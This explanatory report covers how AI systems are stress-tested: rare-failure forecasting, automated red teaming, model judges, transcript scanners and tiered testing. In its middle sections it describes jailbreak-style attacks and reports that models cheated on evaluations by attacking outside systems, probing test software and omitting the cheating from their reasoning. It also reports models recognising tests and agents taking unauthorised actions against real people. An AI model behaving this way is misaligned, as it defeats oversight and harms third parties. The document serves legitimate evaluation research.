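Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst question's failure probability moves toward zero by about the same proportion. If the worst of 100 questions fails once in a million tries and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000, the natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. Taking two thirds again gives −6.1 for 10,000 questions, or one failure in about 460 tries, and then −4.1 for 100,000 questions, or one in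 60. Testers who had seen only safe answers to their 1,000 questions would therefore have good reason to expect failures after release. The actual method transforms the probabilities so that the pattern becomes a straight line, then fits that line to the ten worst questions in the test.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. That accuracy is often enough to tell a failure that will happen every day from one that may never happen. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared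 with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The method doesn't remove the limits on testing. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many questions as the test did. At that ratio, the ten testers' 6,000 conversations could support a forecast for 6 million, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has that many in about an hour and a half. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at larger scales but have not shown that it does. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. If all the test questions were in English, a fault that appears only in Khmer would stay hidden. Finally, they assumed that nobody would adapt their questions to the model's answers.

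The quickest way to estimate the probabilities is to look up the probability that the model assigns to a particular dangerous answer, but outside testers often see only the model's text. They would have to ask each question many times instead, which produces far more answers than people could read. In the most realistic version of their experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions and used software to search the million or more answers for telltale words.

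## How far can automated tests replace human testers?

Software can make thousands of attempts to break a chatbot in the time a person needs for a few dozen. How much this helps with a shortage of testers depends on which part of the work takes up their time. Testers invent tests, run them, score the results and decide what the results mean. Software can now do almost all of the running and much of the inventing and scoring, but people have to tell it what to look for and check its scores. It helps least with deciding what the results mean.

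### Inventing tests

A language model can write test questions much faster than an expert. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in Singapore in which 16 testing firms examined 17 AI applications, most of them already in use. One firm had a model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. Another, Guardrails AI, wrote profiles of people who might use Changi Airport's chatbot, then had a model turn those profiles into many unusual requests.

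New questions can find faults that a fixed set misses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes ASTRAL, a tool that generates its own test prompts and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of questions did.

The software still needs good examples to start from. A firm that tested a Malaysian customer service chatbot used seed prompts to generate attacks tailored to the country's religious and racial sensitivities. Participants in 13 of the 17 Singapore cases said finding or generating relevant test data was a challenge. The hospital could have a model write 10,000 messages about a stroke, but a clinician would have to remove the ones no patient would send.

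### Running tests: people compared with software

The most direct comparison of human and automated testing comes from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode. Visitors try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules, either by typing into a chat window or by connecting their own program. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of Crucible's records, in which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

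The website didn't record which users were running a program, so the researchers inferred it. They counted a session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and one with ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious sessions, they used a statistical classifier and then two language models, which read what the user had sent. Each success rate in the table is the share of cases in which a user eventually solved a challenge.

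| | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average attempts per session | 8 | 472.5 |
| Median time to a solution | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

Automation did better than people largely through persistence. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table called "concessions". An automated session failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the name as "confessions". The chatbot replied that it could not permit the request but printed the table's contents anyway. People were better at finding shortcuts. One user got a secret code in 12 attempts by asking the model to write the answer to a riddle.

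Users chose their own method, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure how much automation would help a given tester. Those who could write an attack program probably already knew more about attacking AI. A visitor who typed three messages and left counted as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people are also more likely to automate when a challenge is hard. That bias should have made automation look worse. Automation still had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although some had only one or two automated solutions.

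Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of the strategies and software try the variations. Their data only weakly support this. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. But some of the second group may have switched methods because they were stuck. To find out which approach works best, researchers would have to assign equally skilled testers to each one at random.

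### From weeks to hours?

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), researchers at the same company, make the bolder claim in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that their AI agent cuts red teaming from weeks to hours. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent then chooses among more than 45 attack methods, disguises the requests (for instance, as role play or in another language), sends them, scores the replies and writes a report.

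In their case study, the agent pursued 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout model. It made 7,727 attempts in about three hours, without anyone writing code. At 60 conversations a day each, the ten testers in the earlier example would need almost 13 days to make as many attempts.

The paper gives no measurements to support the "weeks" figure. Its limitations section notes that nobody compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. It also notes that three hours was enough only because the study used a limited set of attacks and goals, and that a full assessment takes days. The company sells security tools, so it has an interest in the result.

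The headline success rate of 85% also needs care, because it seems to count all 573 "findings", including 152 of low severity. Of the 674 attacks, 401 got the model to comply fully and 20 partially, which is 62%. The same Kimi model wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and the goals came from a list the company already had. The paper therefore gives little evidence about whether an expert would have found worse faults, though it makes a plausible case that software can save testers a lot of programming.

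When software can easily run thousands of prompts, it is also easy to overestimate what a test has covered. In the Singapore report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that happens 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. By the detection formula, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of catching it, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. Software can run either number of prompts, but someone has to choose the right number.

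People also have to supervise automated runs. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says some of the agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

### Scoring with a model judge

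As described earlier, testers often have another model grade open-ended answers. Such a model judge costs little and doesn't get tired.

But judges make systematic errors. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), their scores can depend on how the tester words the instructions or on the order in which two answers appear. Most testing systems either treat the scores as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining scores from several differently worded instructions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites other work showing that models tend to favour their own answers and longer ones.

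Testing more cases doesn't remove such errors. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives a bad answer in 10% of test cases. The judge misses some of the bad answers and wrongly flags a larger number of good ones, so it reports 11%. If the hospital has it score a million cases, it will still report 11%, with a margin of error too small to include the true rate of 10%.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

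The hospital can correct the judge by having clinicians score a small random sample of the same kind of cases. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let x be the clinician's score for a case, 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and let y be the judge's score. The judge scores N cases alone, and the judge and a clinician both score another n cases. The estimated failure rate is:

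(1/N) Σ yᵢ + (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)

The sum over i covers the N cases that only the judge scored, and the sum over j covers the n cases that both the clinician and the judge scored. The hospital takes the judge's failure rate and adds the average difference between the clinician's scores and the judge's.

Suppose the judge flags 3,300 of 30,000 answers, or 11%. Clinicians score another 300 and find that the judge wrongly flagged six good answers and missed three bad ones. The judge therefore overcounted failures by three in 300, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

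The variance measures how much this estimate would change from one random sample to another:

Var(y)/N + Var(x − y)/n

If a yes-or-no score equals 1 in 10% of cases, its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the variance of the judge's scores is close to that. The difference x − y is zero unless the judge is wrong, so the variance of x − y is about 0.03 when the judge's error rate is 3%. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.09/30,000 + 0.03/300 ≈ 0.000103.

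If the hospital used only m human labels, the variance would be 0.09/m. This equals 0.000103 when m is 0.09/0.000103, or about 870, so 300 labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 870 labels alone. At five minutes per label, the clinicians spend 25 hours instead of about 73.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of 300 clinician labels. Even with unlimited automated judgements, those labels would give an estimate only as precise as 900 clinician labels would alone. Another 100 clinician labels would therefore reduce the hospital's uncertainty far more than another million automated judgements.

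Testers can also adjust how much they rely on the judge. They multiply the corrected estimate by a weight λ, multiply the average of the human labels alone by 1 − λ, and add the two. The best weight is:

λ = Cov(x, y) / ((1 + n/N) Var(y))

The covariance, Cov(x, y), is high when the judge and the clinicians often flag the same answers. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In this example the best weight, λ, is about 0.8, and the 300 human labels combined with the judge's give an estimate about as precise as 1,000 human labels would alone. In practice testers have to estimate the weight from their data, so they may gain a little less precision.

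The correction assumes that the clinicians are right, or at least that the hospital wants to measure their opinion. Dorner and colleagues also point out that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so the hospital would need new labels after each major update.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues proved that the savings have a limit. If the judge agrees with a human expert in at least 50% of cases, but no more often than the model succeeds, then no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels testers need by more than half, however many cases the judge scores.

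The proof depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. The best possible gain from any unbiased method is 1/(1 − ρ²). When the judge is wrong at least as often as the model fails, ρ² is at most one half, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − ½) = 2. The result covers labels that testers draw at random.

The limit doesn't apply to the hospital's first example, because the judge was wrong in 3% of cases and the chatbot failed in 10%. But suppose the developer improves the chatbot until it also fails in 3%. About half of the answers the judge flags may then be false alarms. With the simple correction, 300 labels plus 30,000 judged cases give an estimate about as precise as 290 labels alone, so using the judge makes the estimate slightly worse. With the best weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 390 labels if the judge's errors are evenly split between misses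 and false alarms. The same judge therefore helps the hospital less as the chatbot gets safer.

A weak judge can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and testers use its answers as the answer key. Two better models get the same 80 right, plus 5 and 10 of the other 20, respectively. The model with 85 correct answers agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. The model with 90 correct answers scores only 90, so without correction it ranks below the less accurate model.

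Dorner and colleagues tested the limit using general knowledge questions and human comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no judgements, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and was often well below two. When the judge gave probabilities instead, the gain also slightly exceeded two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge. The models date from 2024, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

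The limit is less serious when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a judge can detect a missing emergency number far more reliably than the chatbot can recognise a stroke. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible gain is 2/ε. In the hospital's first example, ε was 0.3, so the gain could be at most 6.7. This suggests dividing a vague question such as "was this good advice?" into smaller ones that a judge can answer reliably.

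### Dividing a budget between judges and experts

The hospital still has to decide how many answers to send to a clinician. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best division for a fixed budget. A cheap rater scores every case, and an expensive one also scores some of them. If the testers choose those cases at random, the best share to send to the expensive rater is:

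p = √((c/h) × E/(V − E))

Here c is the price of a cheap score, h is the price of an expensive one, E is the cheap rater's average squared error, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's scores. For yes-or-no scores, E is the error rate.

Suppose a judge's score costs 2 cents and a clinician's costs $10. With an error rate of 3% and a variance of 0.09, p, the share of cases that clinicians also score, is about 3.2%, or one in 32. If $3,000 were spent only on clinicians, it would buy 300 labels. Split between the judge and clinicians at this rate, it buys judge scores for about 8,900 cases and clinician labels for about 280 of them, which together are as precise as about 800 clinician labels.

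The formula also implies that the hospital should spend the whole budget on clinicians, and none on the judge, if E is at least V × h/(h + c). That condition is met when the chatbot and the judge both have an error rate of 3%, because E (0.03) is then greater than V (0.0291).

Testers can do better if they know where the judge is likely to be wrong. In the "active" method, the chance of sending a case to the expert rises with the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If the judge is wrong about 16% of patients with several illnesses and 1% of patients with a cough, the hospital should send the complicated cases to a clinician four times as often. Above a certain level of uncertainty, it should send every case. To calculate the result, it divides each correction by that case's chance of selection, so that checking more of the complicated cases doesn't distort the average.

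In one experiment, the active method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. However, the "expert" was also a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict its choices. The method gave smaller gains on question-answering data with human labels. Choosing cases actively was little better than choosing them at random on that data, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty didn't vary much.

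The hospital would also need to know the judge's error rate before it could use the formula. When the researchers had no similar data to estimate it from, they had the expensive rater score the first 200 cases. Those labels still count towards the result, but a hospital that can afford only 280 would have only 80 left for cases chosen with the formula.

### What testers in Singapore did

The firms in Singapore had to score real applications within a few weeks. Most used model judges (in 14 of the 17 cases according to the report's text, 13 according to its table). Most also used human reviewers, partly to calibrate the judges. AI Verify Foundation concludes that testing with human reviewers alone won't scale, but that model judges need careful instructions, extensive comparison with human scores and continued monitoring in case they fail unnoticed.

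In one case, software summarised medical reports for Changi General Hospital and recommended follow-up checks. A general score for summary quality may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary useless. The testing firm added a check that compared the key facts with an expert-approved version. It also worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. Ordinary scripts could do both checks without a model judge, but an expert first had to establish the correct facts.

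Most firms used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, and a few took hundreds. In four cases, participants had trouble getting time with the experts they needed to choose risks, label data, check automatic scores and interpret results.

The pilot is good evidence of what testing firms do, but not of how well their judges work, because the foundation didn't ask for the test results and its report doesn't compare the judges' error rates. PwC, one of the firms, warns that a judge may be biased towards an application built on the same family of models, but says it hasn't seen this in its own tests.

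### Reading what the model did

A correct score can still mislead. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because a tool was missing or because it refused to continue. To tell these apart, testers read the transcript, the record of the model's messages and actions. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. At 30 pages each and two minutes a page, 400 transcripts would take one person 400 hours to read.

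Testers therefore use programs called scanners to search the transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one. In its example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that the model had declined to take important steps, often calling them too dangerous. These refusals partly explained the low score, so the score was weak evidence of whether the model could do the tasks.

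A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", meant to show how common refusals were, found a few but missed those that used different words. Finding the others required a scanner that used a language model to interpret the text. Such a scanner is a model judge, and people have to check a sample of its results. Dubois and colleagues say that scanners work better on explicit signs than on subtle ones.

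They also advise testers to read some transcripts before building anything. Useful ones include successes that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. A person who reads these may notice a problem that nobody had thought to scan for.

The US government's testing centre uses scanners to look for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), published under the centre's earlier name, says the centre had too many transcripts for people to read them all. Three model reviewers examine each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the centre reports cases that average at least 5. METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes its scanners for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments.

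### Models that cheat

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a short cut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the test and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

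In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage. An automatic score would have recorded the run as an ordinary failure.

AISI used a model to look for cheating in the transcripts. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases people had found. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so the reported rates are minimums. Staff also read transcripts before AISI publishes a model's capabilities, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

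Asking a model about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for human testers. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Cheating can slow testers down and can also make a whole evaluation unusable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models didn't cheat more often in AISI's tests, but AISI expects they may find methods that are harder to detect. If they do, automation could create more work for skilled testers, because someone may have to examine the transcript from each additional run.

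### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. The clue can be small. Dubois and colleagues mention that in AgentHarm, a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, error messages showed the model a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The problem was discovered only later.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a scanner that searches for signs of such awareness. The scanner can find remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Testers can remove obvious clues, use more realistic tasks and compare the results with behaviour after release. If the hospital's chatbot is careful in 30,000 generated conversations but careless with patients, another 30,000 probably wouldn't reveal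 the difference, but clinicians can discover it by reading real conversations.

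## How can limited tester time be divided across the lifecycle?

Even with automated tests, a testing organisation has to decide which models get its experts' time, and at what stage. If it divides the time equally, each model may get too little for the experts to learn much. The usual alternative is to start with a test that takes little effort and use the result to decide where experts should spend their time.

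### Three tiers of testing

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described a pilot with three tiers. Quick automated tests come first, and worrying or surprising results trigger slower tests that need more people.

| Tier | What testers do | What triggers it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests in many areas | Nothing, since testing starts here | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
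| Standard | Draw out the model's abilities by hand, invent new attacks, study individual successes and failures, do some expert red teaming | Light tests suggest the model is better than earlier ones at something dangerous | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies | A large jump in ability, or a worrying result in the standard tier | Several weeks |

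The institute warned that the light tier has low accuracy and may not show the best a model can do. A clean result from this tier is a reason to spend the experts' time elsewhere, but weak evidence that the model is safe.

To save time, the institute's staff also designed the tests, had them reviewed and drafted the report before they had access to a model, leaving gaps for the results. This moves work out of the short period before a release, when testers are busiest.

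AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", and doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it adopted them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems. The report lists six kinds of test, from automatically graded questions to studies of how AI affects its users, and notes that AISI doesn't use every kind in every area of risk. That fits a tiered approach but doesn't show what prompts a deeper test. Outsiders can't work this out from the list of models either. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government doesn't provide "a running commentary on which models we test", according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

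AISI still runs quick first tests. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, AISI and its US counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used a small selection of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In one, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The results were enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models, which gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

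The second test shows that a quick assessment can miss a capability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but it finished all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help. If its true success rate is 10%, testers making only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of never seeing it finish.

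France's national institute for AI evaluation also recommends starting with light testing and going deeper if there is a signal, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Before starting, testers should settle which decision the test will inform and which results would change it. For example, if the hospital will have a nurse approve every answer whatever the test shows, it doesn't need a test to decide whether to drop that step.

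### Twelve testers and twenty versions

An invented example shows how much time tiers can save. Suppose 12 testers each work 220 days a year, which makes 2,640 days. They face 20 model versions, including checkpoints, finished models and updates. Full manual testing takes 250 days per version, so testing all 20 this way would take 5,000 days. An equal split would give each version 132 days, about half of what a full test needs. With tiers, the team could divide its year like this:

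| Work | Versions | Days per version | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tests | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Standard tests | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Extensive tests | 5 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Monitoring after release | | | 590 |
| Total | | | 2,640 |

The plan depends on how reliably the light tests catch dangerous versions. Suppose five of the 20 versions are dangerous and the light tests miss one dangerous version in five. On average, one dangerous version then passes without any person examining it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But they may well not be independent. For instance, if the light tests stop every run too early, they could miss all the versions whose dangerous abilities only show up in long runs.

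Later tiers can't correct this, because they don't test the versions that passed. They also miss some dangerous versions themselves. If the standard tests miss one in ten of the dangerous versions they receive, only 72% of dangerous versions will reach the extensive tests.

The team couldn't find the problem in its records either, because it gives standard tests only to versions that looked suspicious. To find out how often the light tests miss a dangerous version, it has to give standard tests to some randomly chosen versions that passed. Two such checks would take 120 of the 590 days set aside for monitoring. If one of ten cleared versions were dangerous, the two checks would have a one in five chance of including it. Checking all ten would take 600 days, which is more than the team has left and would leave nobody to monitor the released models.

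False alarms use up time too. If the light tests catch four of the five dangerous versions and wrongly flag six of the 15 harmless ones, those ten versions fill all ten places for standard tests. Three more false alarms would take another 180 days.

An annual budget also doesn't show when testers will be busiest, so they might have enough time over the year and still run out before a release. Even if all 12 testers worked on one extensive test, it would take about 21 working days. If a developer gave them two weeks before a release, they would have 120 tester-days, enough for two standard tests but less than half an extensive one.

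### Stopping a test when the answer is clear

Testers can also save effort within a single test by adjusting the number of attempts at each task to the results so far. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI normally repeated each task ten times for each model. The tenth attempt adds little if a model has solved the task nine times in a row, but ten attempts may be too few if it has solved the task five times and failed four times.

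AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free program that decides when to stop while the test is running. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains the method. As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval. This is a range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default, given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. The program then applies two rules:

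- Precision: it stops when the interval is narrower than a width the tester has chosen. A width of five percentage points pins the score down to about 2.5 points either way.
- Stabilisation: it stops when the interval has almost ceased to shrink, because further runs would add little.

If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end. The program checks both repeats of a single task and whole groups of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark.

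A rough formula for independent pass-or-fail runs shows why some tests can stop much sooner than others. If a model succeeds with probability p, the 97% interval after n runs has a width of about:

4.34 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Setting the width to 0.05 gives n ≈ 7,530 × p(1 − p). A model that succeeds half the time needs about 1,880 runs, and one that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 360. The calculation in optstop is more complicated because it allows for some tasks being harder than others.

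Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, using public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. Each test had about 200 questions, each repeated ten times. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened results with the full ones. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%, and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Savings were greatest for scores on a continuous scale, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail.

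These results are good for ordinary benchmarks, but none of the nine settings was a long agent task, where each run costs most. Pilditch also expects smaller savings from tests with fewer questions or repeats. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so testers shouldn't rely on an interval that only just excludes a dangerous score.

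### Rare successes and rare failures

Stopping early is riskiest when a model almost never succeeds. A string of failures can produce a narrow interval near zero just before the first success, and that success may be what the testers were looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule. With the usual target of five percentage points, the interval itself must be narrower than one point. The stabilisation rule also becomes five times stricter.

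The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. The program stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8% with it. However, the safeguard was set to switch on below 10% in this test, and the current default is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above that default, so the safeguard might not have switched on for a tester using the standard settings.

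The safeguard also works only for rare successes, which are the concern when testing whether a model can build a weapon. The hospital worries about rare failures. If its testers count safe advice as a success, the score will be very high and the program will stop early, so they should count dangerous advice as the "success". Even then, by a calculation like the rule of three, about 350 conversations without dangerous advice would satisfy the stricter precision rule. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations has only a 30% chance of appearing in that many. For pass-or-fail tests, optstop also assumes that the success rate on every question lies between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't measure a rate of one in 1,000.

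### What early stopping saves

The main savings are in computing and waiting time. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, eight attempts at each could take 83 days on a limited connection. A 57% saving would cut that to about 36 days, though the real saving would probably be smaller with so few repeats. The team could use the computing it saved for longer runs of the hardest tasks.

Cutting the number of runs does less to save experts' time. Suppose that in the staffing example, three of the ten days for each light test are spent looking after the runs. Cutting those three days by 81% would save about 49 days across all 20 versions, less than one standard test takes. People would have fewer transcripts to read, but they would still have to write the tasks, notice anything strange and decide whether a result is dangerous. Splitting the scoring between a model judge and experts, as described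 earlier, saves experts' time more directly.

Testers can try optstop at little risk. AISI suggests running it first on finished tests, then alongside new ones without letting it stop them, and only then letting it stop tests. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the institute's testing software logs every run it skips, so others can check the decisions. AISI says it has been exploring uses for optstop in its own work, but does not say that it relies on the tool.

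### Starting with the worst harm

Tiered testing needs a rule for which dangers to look for first. AISI prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Companies' safety policies similarly set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This is sensible when one failure could kill many people and nobody could undo it.

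But less dramatic harms can add up. Suppose the hospital's chatbot misses a stroke in one of every 100,000 conversations and gives the wrong time for taking a medicine in one of every 200. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is about four missed strokes and 1,800 wrong times a year. Most of the wrong times may do no harm, but some medicines are dangerous if taken at the wrong time. Testers who looked only for missed strokes would not find these errors. OpenAI's safety tests had a similar gap before the sycophantic update.

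Testers could rank harms by severity multiplied by frequency instead. But they often don't know the frequency until they test, so they should keep some time for a shallow look at everything.

Severity can also help testers choose between models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking tests because each, when it came out, was a candidate for the best model at hacking among those with downloadable weights. If the strongest model can't do something dangerous, weaker ones probably can't either. This reasoning works less well for honesty or medical advice, where a weaker model may well do worse.

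### Testing what has changed

Testers can also save time by testing each version in proportion to how much it differs from the last one. A hospital that has only changed the colour of the chat window doesn't need clinicians to repeat 500 cases. Testers use the same reasoning when they set triggers for retesting after release.

But the size of a software change doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. Each part of OpenAI's sycophantic update had looked beneficial on its own. A few new words in the hospital's instructions could affect every conversation. So testers need a quick test of behaviour for every version, even when the change looks small.

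Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the hospital orders a full test whenever accuracy falls by three percentage points from one version to the next. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by one point will never trigger a full test, even though accuracy has fallen by ten points in total. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested fully.

### Reusing earlier evidence

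Testers can save the most time when they can build on earlier work. The AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which closely resemble the model to be released but which developers can supply earlier. This would give testers more time, but the institute said it was an open question how to define "sufficiently similar".

Testers can use statistical methods to reuse earlier results. With optstop, if the previous version scored 75%, they can centre their starting estimate for the new version there. Pilditch estimates that when success rates are moderate, results from about 10 to 20 questions will usually override a wrong starting estimate.

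Testers can also give old results partial weight. Suppose the previous version had 1,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, and the new one has had 500. Using only the new conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Counting each old conversation as half a new one gives the equivalent of 1,000 conversations and lowers the limit to 3 in 1,000. But testers can't tell from the data whether one half is the right weight. If the update introduced a fault, including the old conversations makes the new version look safer than it is.

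AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. A tester who had reused the older models' results would have underestimated this risk.

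Old evidence is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding what to skip. If the last version gave bad advice about medicines, the hospital should test that first in the next version. Reusing a good result is safer for parts of the system that haven't changed, such as the alarm that calls a nurse, if the new model still triggers it.

### When can a cheap test stand in for a costly one?

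All these methods assume that tests using few resources predict the results of tests using more. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) named this as a key open scientific question about its testing tiers. In 2026 AISI was still asking a version of that question, whether testers can estimate what a model does with a large computing budget from runs with smaller budgets.

Test runs with a small token budget can sometimes give nearly the same result as runs with a much larger one. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, but a much larger budget barely raised its success rate.

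AISI says that until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed results in hacking tests, because many models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Around 8% of AISI's narrower hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. A test with a small token budget can therefore stop being a good substitute for a longer one when a new generation of models arrives.

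*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) goes further in criticizing light tests. It argues that benchmarks suit early warning poorly because they can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is precise enough for a benchmark, developers can also train a model on similar tasks, which may make the model look more capable than it is. A model may also look less capable than it is because a website asks it to prove it is human or a tool breaks. A person can clear such obstacles in a few long tests but not in hundreds of short ones. On this view, the light tier is weakest at giving early warning, which the other tiers need from it.

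Testers can learn more from runs with small compute budgets by measuring partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the simulated network attack by 32 milestones, so a model that never finishes can still show progress. Testers can also try several budgets and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it understates what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer increases what a model can do.

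To check a quick test properly, testers would have to run it and the slower one on the same versions and count how many dangerous versions the quick test missed. To show with 95% confidence that the quick test misses fewer than one in 20, they would need to run it on 59 dangerous versions without a miss. The team in the example meets five a year, so this would take about 12 years, and the models would change completely in that time. After one year without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

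Testers can't wait that long, but they can set the light tier's threshold well below the level that worries them. A clean result is then more reassuring, though a flag doesn't show that a version is dangerous. For the team in the example, each extra false alarm would take 60 days of standard testing.

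## How has the US military organised lifecycle testing?

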